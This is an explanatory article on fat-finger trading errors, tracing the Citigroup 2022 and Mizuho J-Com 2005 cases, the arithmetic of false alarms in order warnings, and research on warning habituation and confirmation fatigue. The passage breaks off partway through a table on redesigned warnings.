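# Overridden warnings and confirmation fatigue in fat-finger trading errors

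## How an order is checked before it reaches the market

A fat-finger error is an order or payment that differs from what the operator intended because of a mistake in entering it, such as adding an extra zero, typing a price into the quantity field, or entering a sale as a purchase. On an electronic market such an order can trade almost at once, so banks, brokers and exchanges run automatic checks on orders before they trade. Some checks stop the order, while others only warn the person who entered it, who may override the warning by sending the order anyway.

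In several large errors, the software warned the operator, who dismissed the warning and continued. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell US$58 million of shares, entered a sale of US$444 billion, and overrode the warnings on the screen. Other controls stopped most of it, but US$1.4 billion of shares had been sold before the trader cancelled the rest. The explanation for such cases is partly psychological, but it also includes where each check takes place, what it measures, who sees the result, and what happens to the order in the meantime.

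### From the trader's screen to the exchange

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, fined Citigroup over the 2022 order. Its *Final Notice* (2024) describes how an order moved through the bank. Other firms use different software, but the stages are common.

Traders enter and track orders in software called an order management system. Citigroup's trader was entering a basket, a set of orders in many securities that go out together. To build one, a trader picked a share index and entered either the total money value (the notional value) or the number of index units, each of which had its own field. The system turned this into one order per company. When the trader clicked to execute, a window listed every limit the basket had exceeded. A second window then showed the number of orders and their total value for final confirmation.

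From there the orders went to an execution algorithm, a program that trades an order over time. Selling a large block all at once would push the price down, so the algorithm cuts the block (the parent order) into small pieces (child orders) and releases them gradually. A common type, the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, sizes the pieces by how much of the stock has usually traded at each time of day. Citigroup's algorithmic system also had its own checks, which notified a monitoring desk of each large incoming order and suspended orders that were going out too fast or whose price had moved too far since they arrived.

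A smart order router then passed the child orders to exchanges and other venues, which run further checks. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from a futures industry trade body, describes the main ones: a maximum order size, a price collar that holds or rejects orders priced outside a band around a reference price, and market-wide pauses of seconds or minutes when prices move too far too fast.

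FIA wants order size checked at three points on this route, each against a different limit. The trader's limit is based on the trader's own risk tolerance, the broker's on what the broker has settled on for that customer, and the exchange's on what the market in that product can absorb. The last check is therefore the crudest, because the exchange can tell that an order is large for the market but not that it is a thousand times what the desk meant to sell. Some orders also skip a stage, as at Citigroup, where a trader could send orders straight to the router, past the algorithm and its checks.

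### Who sees the check, and what happens if nobody reacts

A soft limit is a threshold that triggers a warning the operator can override, while a hard limit stops the order and the individual operator cannot override it. Regulators call these soft and hard blocks. A confirmation box asks the operator to confirm an action before it takes effect, and it need not depend on a threshold. An information alert notifies monitoring staff about an order without stopping or changing it. An order suspension holds an order already on its way until somebody releases or cancels it.

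| Check | Who sees it | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | The trader, and at some firms monitoring staff | The order waits |
| Hard limit | The trader | The order is dead, whatever the trader does |
| Confirmation box | The trader | The order waits |
| Information alert | A monitoring desk | The order goes on and trades |
| Order suspension | A monitoring desk | The untraded part stays where it is |

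A soft limit or a confirmation box blocks the order unless the trader clicks through it. An information alert doesn't block the order, so it depends on the receiving desk having enough staff to act on it. A suspension holds the order until someone releases it, but at Citigroup the desk that monitored suspensions also had the authority to release the orders.

Regulators define a hard limit differently. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and that fined Citigroup, defines it as a limit that an individual trader cannot override. On that wording, a limit that the head of the desk could waive might still count. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, is stricter. ESMA does not regard a limit as hard if the trader or the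 trading desk can lift it. A third party's consent does not change this unless the firm has first reviewed the limit itself, and the trader must not get round the limit by splitting the order.

ESMA also wants soft-limit warnings to go to monitoring staff as well as the trader, and several warnings in a row to trigger a separate alert. This is presumably because, if only the person who made the error sees a warning, the check depends entirely on that person's attention.

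### What the thresholds measure

Most limits on a single order use one of four measures: the quantity, the notional value (quantity times price), the quantity as a share of average daily volume (ADV, the average number of the company's shares traded in a day), and the distance between the order's price and the market price.

Suppose a client tells a broker to sell 120,000 shares of a company at no less than €19.80 each. The shares trade at €20, and 300,000 of them change hands on an average day. The order and its limits are invented, except for the figures of 30% and 95% of average daily volume (ADV), which Citigroup's order management system used in 2022.

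| Measure | This order | Soft limit | Hard limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 120,000 shares | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | Passes |
| Notional value | €2.4 million | €5 million | €20 million | Passes |
| Share of ADV | 40% | 30% | 95% | Warning |
| Distance from market price | 1% | 3% | 10% | Passes |

The order trips one soft limit and no hard limit. The trader knows that the client wants the sale and correctly overrides the warning.

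If the trader swaps two digits and types 210,000, the notional value is €4.2 million and the order is 70% of ADV, so it trips only the same soft limit. The trader sees the same warning window with one number changed. If the trader adds a zero instead, the order is for 1,200,000 shares, worth €24 million and four times ADV, and three hard limits stop it. Hard limits are good at catching absurd errors, but plausible ones are left to the soft limits, in a range where correct orders set off the same warnings.

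The price measure catches other errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that produces a limit price of €1.98, 90% below the market. But the check that FIA describes compares the order's limit price with a reference price, and an order to sell at whatever price the market offers has no limit price.

Size limits can also miss an oversized order if the system checks only the child orders it is split into. An algorithm might cut the 1,200,000 shares into 800 child orders of 1,500, each worth €30,000 and equal to half a percent of ADV, and every one would pass every limit in the table. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size limits to the parent order as well as to the children, and to check the running total of the children against the parent in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. According to the PRA, a Citigroup system produced 1,066,493 child orders from one client order in May 2021,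 at about 600 a second, after a software bug had switched off the check for duplicates.

If nobody has set a size limit for an instrument, the check cannot catch an oversized order. FIA therefore says the system should refuse any order in that instrument.

### Slips and mistakes

Typing 210,000 for 120,000 is a slip, because the trader intended the right number but typed the wrong one. If the trader had misread the client's message and believed that the client wanted to sell 210,000 shares, the same keystrokes would have been a mistake, because they carried out a wrong intention. The distinction comes from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. As *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarizes it, a slip is an error in carrying out a plan that would have worked, and a mistake is an error in choosing the goal or the means. *What do family physicians consider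 an error?* notes that Reason linked slips to failures of attention. People call both "mistakes" in everyday English, and usually do the same when they talk about fat-finger errors.

Slips and mistakes need different warnings. After a slip, the trader has the right number in mind, so a warning works if it shows the number the system received where the trader will compare the two. The FCA's account of a good pop-up, which lets traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" the order, fits this case. After a mistake, reviewing the order is useless because the screen shows what the trader expects to see. The warning has to add information the trader isn't already relying on, such as the client's original message or the size of the client's past orders, or bring in another person who has read the instruction independently.

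ESMA recommends that overriding a soft limit should take active input, such as retyping the order's details. This should catch many slips, since few people swap the same two digits twice. It should do little to catch mistakes, because a trader who believes the wrong number is right will type it again.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. At Citigroup, the trader entered 58 million in the field for index units instead of the field for money value. The FCA calls this an inputting error, but does not establish whether the trader meant to use the money field and hit the wrong one, or briefly believed the units field was correct. Retyping would help more in the first case than in the second.

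### Why firms warn when they could block

The obvious remedy is to turn every soft limit into a hard one. Firms do not, because large and strange orders are often genuine.

The PRA describes an order from May 2018 that looked like an error by any of the usual measures but was exactly what the client wanted. The client was moving its shares from a competitor bank to Citigroup, and asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same shares simultaneously at the day's closing price. The position in one company was 3,516,027 shares, which was one and a half times the average daily volume and worth more than the €20 million that the exchange allowed in a single order.

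The exchange rejected Citigroup's purchase order, so staff split it into two smaller ones. The first, for 2,000,000 shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction in time, but the second did not. Nobody noticed until after the auction that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale, so the bank bought 2,000,000 shares without an offsetting sale. The closing price jumped, then fell back the next morning, leaving Citigroup with a loss of US$2.7 million. Poor handling caused much of the damage, since the monitoring software did not link the purchase to the sale and the trader had not told the desk about them, but the trouble began when a size limit, working as designed, blocked a correct order.

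Price limits have the same weakness. FIA notes that price bands can become too narrow in thinly traded products and in stressed markets, and genuine orders look most unusual when markets are stressed. It also cautions exchanges against making their size limits too restrictive. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have hard limits, but ESMA treats soft limits as flexible warnings that a trader may override.

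Firms set the soft limit low enough to catch plausible errors, but at that level it also flags many ordinary orders. Traders who override the warning are therefore usually right to do so.

### Four ways of not reading a warning

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, and it happens without a decision. A trader who sees the same window fifty times a day will probably look at it for less time by the fiftieth, and may not notice the change.

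Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts when there are many and few matter. It can happen even when the alerts all look different, and the person may know they are ignoring them. Someone who has learned that ADV warnings nearly always concern correct orders has a reason to skip the next one, even if not a good enough one.

Confirmation fatigue is a form of alert fatigue in which people come to approve requests without reading them. The result is worse than with an information alert, which people ignore by doing nothing. A soft limit holds the order until somebody responds, so a trader who wants to move on has to click, and the click sends the order.

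Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. It comes from too much trust in the system, whereas alert fatigue comes from too little trust in its alerts, and it can happen the first time someone uses the system. For example, a trader might send an order without checking the quantity the software filled in against the client's message. The same trader may well click through the warnings too, believing that the software's numbers are usually right and its warnings are usually wrong.

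The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that Citigroup's screen may have trained traders over time to override warnings without reading them. This is a lawyer's inference, though a sensible one, and such an effect is hard to prove in a particular case.

The PRA also describes an earlier and much smaller incident on the same desk, which provides better evidence. In November 2020 a trader was sending out a US$12.5 million basket to hedge a purchase from a client when a window warned that some of the orders carried a client's price limit. The trader closed the window and sent the basket, and indicated afterwards that traders frequently got that message because of problems with market data and price limits. Execution took so long that the trader checked again with a colleague. The message had been correct, because a software update had wrongly applied client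 price limits to the bank's own trades.

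## The J-Com order and the arithmetic of false alarms

Frequent false warnings may also help explain a much more expensive error. In December 2005 an employee of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities overrode a warning on an order that cost the firm about 40 billion yen, then worth more than US$300 million. Two courts heard the case, so there is an unusually detailed record of what was on the screen, who looked at it and how the firm had set its limits.

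### Two presses of Enter

Shares in J-Com, a small staffing company, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on the morning of 8 December 2005. A client asked Mizuho to sell one share at 610,000 yen. The employee who handled the order entered 610,000 shares at 1 yen.

SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a set of seminar slides from a Japanese software-law foundation, gives the facts of the court case minute by minute. The order terminal displayed the warning "Beyond price limit". The employee saw it, did not check what it meant, and pressed Enter twice, which activated the terminal's "Ignore" function. The order went out at 9:27:56.

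A colleague watching the market saw that J-Com had its first traded price and that somebody was offering an enormous number of shares, and told the people nearby. The employee then admitted placing an order in J-Com. The colleague looked up the order, recognized the mistake and entered a cancellation at 9:29:21, 85 seconds after the order. By then 1,822 shares had traded.

Staff at the exchange had also spotted the order by about 9:28. Their screen flagged orders of more than 5,000 units, whereas the warning on Mizuho's terminal was based on price. This order was far above the threshold, so they suspected a mistake and telephoned Mizuho.

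A fault in the exchange's software kept the cancellation from taking effect, so the shares kept selling for another eight minutes, until Mizuho bought the rest of its own order. The Japan Times' *The unthinkable at the TSE* (2005) put the loss at around 40 billion yen, compared with an estimated several hundred million yen if the cancellation had worked. The lower figure better measures what heeding the warning could have saved on an exchange that worked properly.

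### A warning about the price

The price of 1 yen was absurd, but the order was also impossible to fill because it was for about 42 times the 14,500 J-Com shares that existed. The warning, "Beyond price limit", did not mention the quantity and would have been just as accurate for an order slightly outside the permitted range.

Mizuho later argued that the correct order would have triggered the same warning. The lawyer Matsushima (松島, 2013) sets out the argument in *みずほ証券株式会社 vs株式会社東京証券取引所（株の誤発注事件の控訴審）*. Before a new share had its first traded price, the terminal compared each order with an indicative price, which was 971,000 yen for J-Com, and warned about any sale at 871,000 yen or less. The client's price of 610,000 yen was well below that. By 9:20 the exchange was displaying a bid of 672,000 yen, so by Mizuho's account even a sale at the going price would have triggered the warning.

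Mizuho said this while trying to reduce its share of the blame. But if the account is right, an employee who had typed everything correctly would have had to click through the same message.

A limit on the order's value could not have caught the error either. One share at 610,000 yen and 610,000 shares at 1 yen both come to 610,000 yen, so swapping the price and quantity leaves the value unchanged.

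The terminal accepted the erroneous sale but blocked an order to reverse it. At about 9:35 that morning, another Mizuho employee tried to buy back the shares, but the purchase exceeded one of the terminal's limits. The employee entered an order for 500 shares instead, decided that buying in such small amounts would take too long, and switched to an exchange-connected terminal without such limits. The limit was probably on monetary value, because buying back the remaining shares at market prices required an order worth hundreds of billions of yen, whereas the erroneous sale was worth almost nothing at the price entered.

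### "From time to time"

A Mizuho spokesman said that the warning "shows up from time to time" and that the employee must have ignored it carelessly (The Yomiuri Shimbun, *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities*, 2005). The spokesman was guessing at a colleague's state of mind within two days of the order, and gave no count of warnings. The explanation is still plausible even if the warning was not very frequent, because someone who sees a message twice a week will stop taking it seriously if it has never pointed to an error.

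The same error had happened before. In November 2001, the Japanese arm of UBS Warburg meant to sell 16 shares of Dentsu, an advertising company that had also just listed in Tokyo, at 610,000 yen each, but offered 610,000 shares at 16 yen. The Yomiuri Shimbun reports that Deutsche Securities made a similar mistake with shares of the carmaker Isuzu in December 2001, but the order reached the exchange just before the close and did not trade.

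These orders show that brokers had reason to expect the slip by 2005 and that a new listing was a particularly bad time for it, though they are not evidence about warnings. The exchange had no daily price limits for a new share until it had its first traded price. Those limits would normally have made a price of 1 yen stand out.

### How the courts judged the override

Mizuho sued the exchange for about 41.5 billion yen. According to The Japan Times (2006), this was the first time a broker had sued the exchange's operator over share trading.

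The Tokyo District Court ruled in December 2009. Senzu's (2013) legal case note, *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任*, quotes the passage on Mizuho's fault. The court called the swap of price and quantity an elementary mistake, described sending the order despite the warning as extremely careless, and found that the firm lacked adequate controls against such simple errors. It concluded that Mizuho's negligence was serious.

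Tojo (東城, 2010), in *ジェイコム株誤発注事件*, lists the reasons for the finding about controls. Mizuho had never told its staff how to respond to warnings. It had distributed a manual, but the employee had not read it. The firm had no order limit based on the number of shares in issue, and it did not require a second person to check an order that had triggered a warning.

The court nevertheless put 70% of the fault on the exchange and 30% on Mizuho. The exchange ran one of the world's largest markets on a system that could not cancel this order, and its staff saw the order but delayed the decision to halt trading.

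That split applied only to part of the loss, so Mizuho fared worse than the percentages suggest. The exchange's rules exempted it from liability unless it had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and the court found gross negligence only from 9:35, the time by which the exchange should have stopped trading. Mizuho therefore bore all of the earlier loss. The later loss was about 15 billion yen, and the exchange owed 70% of it, or 10.5 billion, plus 200 million for legal fees. Mizuho recovered about a quarter of what it had claimed.

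The Tokyo High Court upheld the award in July 2013. Its reasoning about the exchange differed, since it considered only the failure to halt trading, not the software fault itself, to be gross negligence. It was at least as severe on Mizuho as the first court. Matsushima reports that the court attributed the ignored warning to the employee's lack of study and the firm's lack of guidance, and called the absence of a shares-in-issue limit and a second check serious defects. The court thought a reduction of at least 30% was appropriate.

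The argument that the correct order would also have triggered the warning did not help Mizuho, and it shouldn't have helped much. The warning still gave the employee a chance to check the order, and one look at the quantity field would have revealed the mistake, because the employee knew the client was selling a single share. The argument is much more useful for explaining why the employee didn't look.

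Legal commentators disagreed about the split. Senzu thought Mizuho's share was too small. He compared the firm to a householder who starts a fire through gross negligence and then complains that the firefighters were slow. He also pointed out that under Japanese law a consumer who mistypes an online order and ignores a warning screen can be bound by the whole contract, so it seemed odd that a professional broker carried only 30%.

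In *システム開発・運用と重過失*, the law professor Yanaga (弥永, 2013) doubted that the court should have reduced the award at all for the loss after 9:35. He argued that when a patient injures himself and then suffers from a doctor's malpractice, his fault for the original injury does not normally reduce the compensation the hospital owes him. He also noted press reports that Mizuho had appealed again, to the Supreme Court.

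The two analogies concern who should pay once the order is in the market. They do not explain why a professional would click through the warning, which depends largely on how often such warnings are right.

### How many warnings point to a real error

The share of warnings that point to a real error is called the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on three numbers:

- p, the proportion of orders that contain an error
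- s, the detection rate, or the proportion of wrong orders that trigger a warning
- f, the false alarm rate, or the proportion of correct orders that trigger one anyway

Out of all orders, a proportion sp are wrong and trigger a warning. The correct orders make up a proportion 1 − p, and a proportion f of those trigger a warning too, which adds f(1 − p). The share of real errors among all the warnings is therefore:

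PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one order in 10,000 contains an error, and the system detects 95% of errors but gives a false alarm on 2% of correct orders. These figures are invented, but they describe a check that most people would call accurate. Out of a million orders, 100 are wrong, and 95 of those trigger a warning. Of the 999,900 correct orders, 19,998 also trigger one. The system therefore gives 20,093 warnings, of which about one in 212 is for a real error.

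If reading a warning and comparing it with the order takes 20 seconds, finding one error takes about 70 minutes. A trader who sends 200 orders a day would see about four warnings daily, and one that caught a real error roughly every ten or eleven weeks.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Warnings per real error | Reading time per real error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 212 | 70 minutes |
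| The system detects every error | 201 | 67 minutes |
| False alarms on 1% of correct orders | 106 | 35 minutes |
| False alarms on 0.1% of correct orders | 12 | 4 minutes |
| One error in 1,000 orders | 22 | 7 minutes |
| One error in 100,000 orders | 2,106 | Nearly 12 hours |

Better detection hardly helps, because real errors are already a tiny part of the total. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but for half of all warnings to be real, the system could give a false alarm on only about one correct order in 10,500, making false alarms about as rare as errors. As the last two rows show, if a careful firm's training makes errors ten times rarer but its limits stay the same, each warning becomes about ten times less likely to be real.

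Writing the same formula in odds makes the effect of a single warning easier to see. Before any warning, the odds that an order is wrong are 1 to 9,999. A warning multiplies those odds by s/f, here 0.95/0.02 or 47.5, which brings them to about 1 to 210. The warning is informative, since an error is nearly fifty times as likely after it as before, but errors are so rare to begin with that the order is still almost certainly fine.

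By Mizuho's account, the J-Com warning lacked even that much information. If every sale at or near the market price triggered the message that morning, s and f were both close to 1 for sell orders, the ratio was 1, and the message's appearance gave the employee no evidence about whether the order was wrong.

This arithmetic is limited because it treats all warnings alike. One in 212 is an average over orders that are slightly unusual and orders that are ridiculous. Almost no correct sell order is for more shares than the company has issued, so a warning triggered by that condition would be real nearly every time. The average describes only what a trader can infer from seeing the usual window again without reading the order behind it, which is unfortunately how many people use warnings.

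### Whether it is rational to click through

If 211 warnings in 212 are false, dismissing them seems more reasonable than careless. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar argument about computer security in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Millions of people are expected to spend time and effort every day following security advice to avoid a harm that affects few of them, and the effort can easily outweigh the harm. His example was browser warnings about a website's certificate, the digital document used to verify its identity. He argued that practically all the certificate warnings users saw were false alarms. On this view, users who ignored the advice were acting reasonably.

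This cost-benefit argument can be applied to trading with figures. Suppose a trader's time costs the firm 30,000 yen an hour, another invented number. Reading one warning then costs about 167 yen, and finding one real error costs about 35,000 yen. If reading a warning always reveals the error, reading them all is worthwhile whenever the average error would cost more than 35,000 yen, which is a very low threshold for a broker handling institutional orders.

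Rare large losses make the case for reading warnings much stronger. Suppose the J-Com order would have cost about 300 million yen if the cancellation had worked. That would pay for reading 1.8 million warnings, which is every warning at a firm with 100 traders for about eighteen years, at four warnings per trader per day. The actual loss of around 40 billion yen would have paid for reading about 240 million warnings.

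This calculation makes reading every warning look better than it is, for two reasons. It assumes that a trader is as alert at the 212th warning as at the first, which is doubtful. It also counts only wages, although the delay can matter more. On an order worth 100 million yen, a price move of 0.01% against the client while the trader is reading costs 10,000 yen, or sixty times the cost of the trader's time. The price could equally move in the client's favour, so the delay is mostly a risk and not a steady cost, but a trader with an urgent order in a falling market will see it as a cost.

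Even with large allowances for both points, Herley's argument does not show that a broker should let its staff dismiss every warning. In his examples, the harm to each user is small and the warnings are almost never right. In trading, a single missed error can cost the broker more than years of staff time spent reading warnings.

The argument does explain why an individual trader would dismiss warnings. The trader spends the 20 seconds and faces the impatient client, while the firm bears most of the loss. Mizuho Financial Group's *誤発注に係る再発防止に向けた改善策の策定について* (2006), the improvement plan that followed the J-Com order, lists reprimands or warnings for eleven employees of Mizuho Securities and a 50% pay cut for its president for three months. These penalties were real but tiny compared with the loss.

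A trader's own experience also encourages dismissing warnings. Most of the errors that warnings catch are small, and most traders will never enter an order like the one for J-Com. A trader who dismisses warnings for years may save hours and lose very little, and will conclude that the habit is sound. It takes the orders of a whole firm or market to show how expensive the rare large errors are. Even if a trader is right that a warning is probably false, dismissing it can be a bad rule for the firm, because that judgment ignores how much the firm could lose if the warning is correct.

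A trader with limited attention should focus on the warnings where an error would be expensive. But "Beyond price limit" was the same message whether the order was for one share or for 610,000, so it didn't help the trader identify those warnings.

### What Mizuho changed

Two weeks after the error, Japan's financial regulator ordered Mizuho Securities to improve its operations, and the firm submitted its plan on 20 January 2006. Some changes took effect as interim measures, and the firm promised to change the order system by the end of March.

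The most useful change was probably a maximum order quantity based on the number of shares in issue. The J-Com order was for more shares than the company had issued, and a limit of this kind produces almost no false alarms. Mizuho Financial Group also planned to change the money and quantity limits above which the system refused an order, and to strengthen the checks on new listings before their first trade. Both the J-Com and Dentsu cases involved new listings that had not yet traded.

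A second group of changes concerned who could dismiss a warning. An interim rule required someone other than the person entering the order to check each warning and approve its release. In the redesigned system, only qualified staff could release the most important warnings. Ranking warnings this way can raise the positive predictive value of the top group, provided the firm keeps that group small. The interim rule did not change the proportion of false alarms, so if one warning in 212 was a real error, two people would have had to look at each of the other 211.

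The firm also stopped sales staff from entering orders, began monitoring large orders in new listings as they arrived, set up a room to watch for abnormal orders, and expanded its terminal training. The court later criticized the fact that nobody had told the employee what to do about a warning. The training addressed that problem, but a trained employee would still have faced the same rate of false alarms.

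Finally, the plan called for larger screens and an audible alarm. These make a warning harder to overlook, but the employee who sent the J-Com order had seen the warning.

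## What experiments show about repeated warnings

The J-Com case can't show whether repetition had dulled the employee's attention or the employee had judged from experience that the warning was probably false. Computer security researchers have been better able to distinguish these explanations because they can show the same warning to hundreds of people and control whether it is true. They studied web users, students and people paid for small online tasks, not traders, so applying their results to a trading desk requires some inference.

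### Browser warnings in everyday use

People do not ignore all warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that most people do not click through the security warnings that web browsers show. They used the reporting tools in Firefox and Chrome to record 25.4 million warnings and how users responded during normal browsing. The users had agreed to share usage statistics.

Browsers show a malware warning for sites listed as spreading harmful software, and a phishing warning for sites listed as trying to steal passwords. A certificate warning means the browser could not verify a site's identity. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through.

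| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings more often than not. They overrode warnings most often where false alarms were most common, which is roughly what one would expect if people learn how reliable a warning is. The list of dangerous sites is almost never wrong, whereas a certificate warning often means only that the site's owner has set something up badly.

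Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a gap that false alarms do not explain. Part of it arose because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two faulty sites, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. In Firefox this user has overridden one warning out of two, or 50%, and in Chrome nine out of ten, or 90%, though the behavior is identical. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that the blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

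A trading firm's override rate has the same weakness. If the software repeats a warning every time a trader amends and resubmits one genuine order, the rate rises even though nobody has become less careful.

The time people took is more suggestive of inattention. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users were also quickest with the most common error, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust. They clicked through 82% of these warnings, compared with 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates.

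Akhawe and Felt consider this pattern consistent with warning fatigue. It is also consistent with good judgment, if untrusted issuers mostly turn up on harmless sites such as a user's own home server. They doubt the second explanation because Firefox users accepted every type of error at similar rates. But Firefox showed the type of error only in a final window, which took two clicks to reach. Most users had probably made up their minds by then, so the Firefox figures are weak evidence against good judgment as an explanation.

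In two earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through certificate warnings that closely resembled the one in Firefox, compared with 33% in the field. Newer wording may explain some of the difference. The laboratory setting may also have mattered, since 46% of participants in one of the studies said they had clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Feeling safe makes a laboratory a poor guide to real behavior, but wanting to finish the task is less of a problem when studying traders, who have their own tasks to finish and clients waiting.

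Expertise does not seem to help much either. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Linux, an operating system popular with technically skilled people, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. Linux gives no special protection against a site that tricks people into typing their passwords, so its users were not safer in ignoring the warnings. Skilled users may be more confident, but this is a guess because the browser data did not measure skill. The difference is still a reason not to assume that professionals read warnings more carefully than the public.

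### Telling inattention from judgment

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant. An override rate counts people who understood the warning and went ahead anyway together with those who did not read it.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, includes in its review of earlier work a 2012 experiment in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those who ignored it, 56% blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Such answers are only as good as people's insight into their own habits. A better method is to change what the warning says and see whether behavior changes.

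In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 2,277 people recruited online, who thought they were reviewing games. One game site appeared to need new software, and participants saw what looked like a Windows prompt for permission to install it. The prompt named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the groups and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for the other half.

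With an ordinary window, 63% installed the software from the real Microsoft and 61% installed it from the fake one. The publisher's name, the only clue to the danger, made almost no difference. Afterwards the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher from a list. Of the 53 people in this group who had installed the fake software, 44 could not identify the publisher, so their overrides were uninformed and the other nine were informed.

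Other groups saw windows with features designed to draw attention to the publisher's name. The most demanding version made people retype the name before they could install. With this version, the share of people who installed the fake software fell to 32%, while 60% still installed the real software. The share who installed the fake without being able to name it fell much further, from 51% to 8%.

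But 23 of the 96 people who had to retype the fake name could identify it afterwards and had installed the software anyway. Getting people to read a warning solves only part of the problem, because some will read it and disagree. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the odd name often said that their antivirus software would protect them. The researchers added a line to counter this belief, stating that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognize. People who saw this line installed the fake 43% of the time, but the improvement over the ordinary window fell just short of statistical significance.

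In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 people to answer as many pop-up windows as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and a status line in each window counted the windows so far. Halfway through, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early on full pay, so people had no good reason to ignore it. Only 14% of those with an ordinary window responded the first time the instruction appeared.

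Most of the others had presumably not read the instruction, since following it would have saved them time with no downside, though one participant admitted to carrying on because the task was fun. The inattention was reasonable in a way, because the typical participant had already dismissed 54 windows in which the status line was useless and had learned to skip it.

### How attention fades and recovers

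Two related brain-scanning studies show habituation more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same decline for pictures of ordinary software, though it was steeper for security warnings. They conclude that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not of laziness or carelessness.

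Less brain activity does not by itself mean worse decisions, because a person may recognize a familiar warning with little effort and still respond correctly. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two experiments to test whether decisions also get worse.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a scanner for about half an hour on each of five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 40 different warnings, each four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed from one showing to the next. A polymorphic warning might have a red background, carry a symbol, jiggle or grow larger. New pictures each day let the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

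The average number of points where people's eyes rested on each picture fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Each repetition within a day lowered the count by about 0.25, and by the next morning it had risen by about 0.37, so a night's rest restored roughly half of the drop over four showings. The eye-tracking data also showed this recovery shrinking over the week, though the brain scans did not clearly confirm it.

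In the second experiment, which measured behavior, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday for three weeks. They used their own phones and an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit for breaking them too often.

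At the start, students in both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warning kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these decisions, which shows how the decline builds up. For the unchanging warning, and leaving out the effect of breaks, the model gives:

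ln(odds of rejecting a risky app) = 2.082 − 0.027n

Here n is the number of warnings the student has already seen. Each warning lowers the odds of rejecting the app by about 2.7%, too little to notice from one day to the next. The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. The formula gives an 89% chance of rejecting the app at n = 0 and a 54% chance at n = 71. With the changing warning, the odds fell by only about 1.2% per warning.

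A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half the size of the effect.

These students saw about as many warnings per day as the invented trader who sends 200 orders, but about 37% of their warnings listed a forbidden permission, whereas only one of the trader's 212 warnings pointed to a real error. If attention fades this much when more than a third of warnings require action, it could well fade faster on a trading desk, although a trader has much more at stake than course credit.

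Another possible explanation is that the students reasonably concluded that the warnings were empty, since no student who installed a risky app suffered any harm. Vance and colleagues reply that the same was true for students who saw the changing warning, yet their adherence fell much less. This is a good argument that appearance matters, because a judgment about whether apps are dangerous should not depend on the color of the window. But adherence in the changing-warning group still fell by 11 percentage points, and some of that drop may have been a reasoned loss of faith in the warnings.

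### Which redesigns kept working

Making a warning more conspicuous helped only while it was new. In the experiment with the fake publisher, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues printed the publisher's name in yellow on black, following the standard advice for safety labels. Installations of the fake software fell from 61% to 39%, nearly as good a result as some of the more elaborate designs produced. In the five-minute experiment, where people saw the window repeatedly, the same colors had almost no effect.

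| Window | Typical number seen before the change | Time spent on the first | Time spent on the last before the change | Noticed the change at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 10.5 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 9.7 seconds | 1.0 second | 15% |
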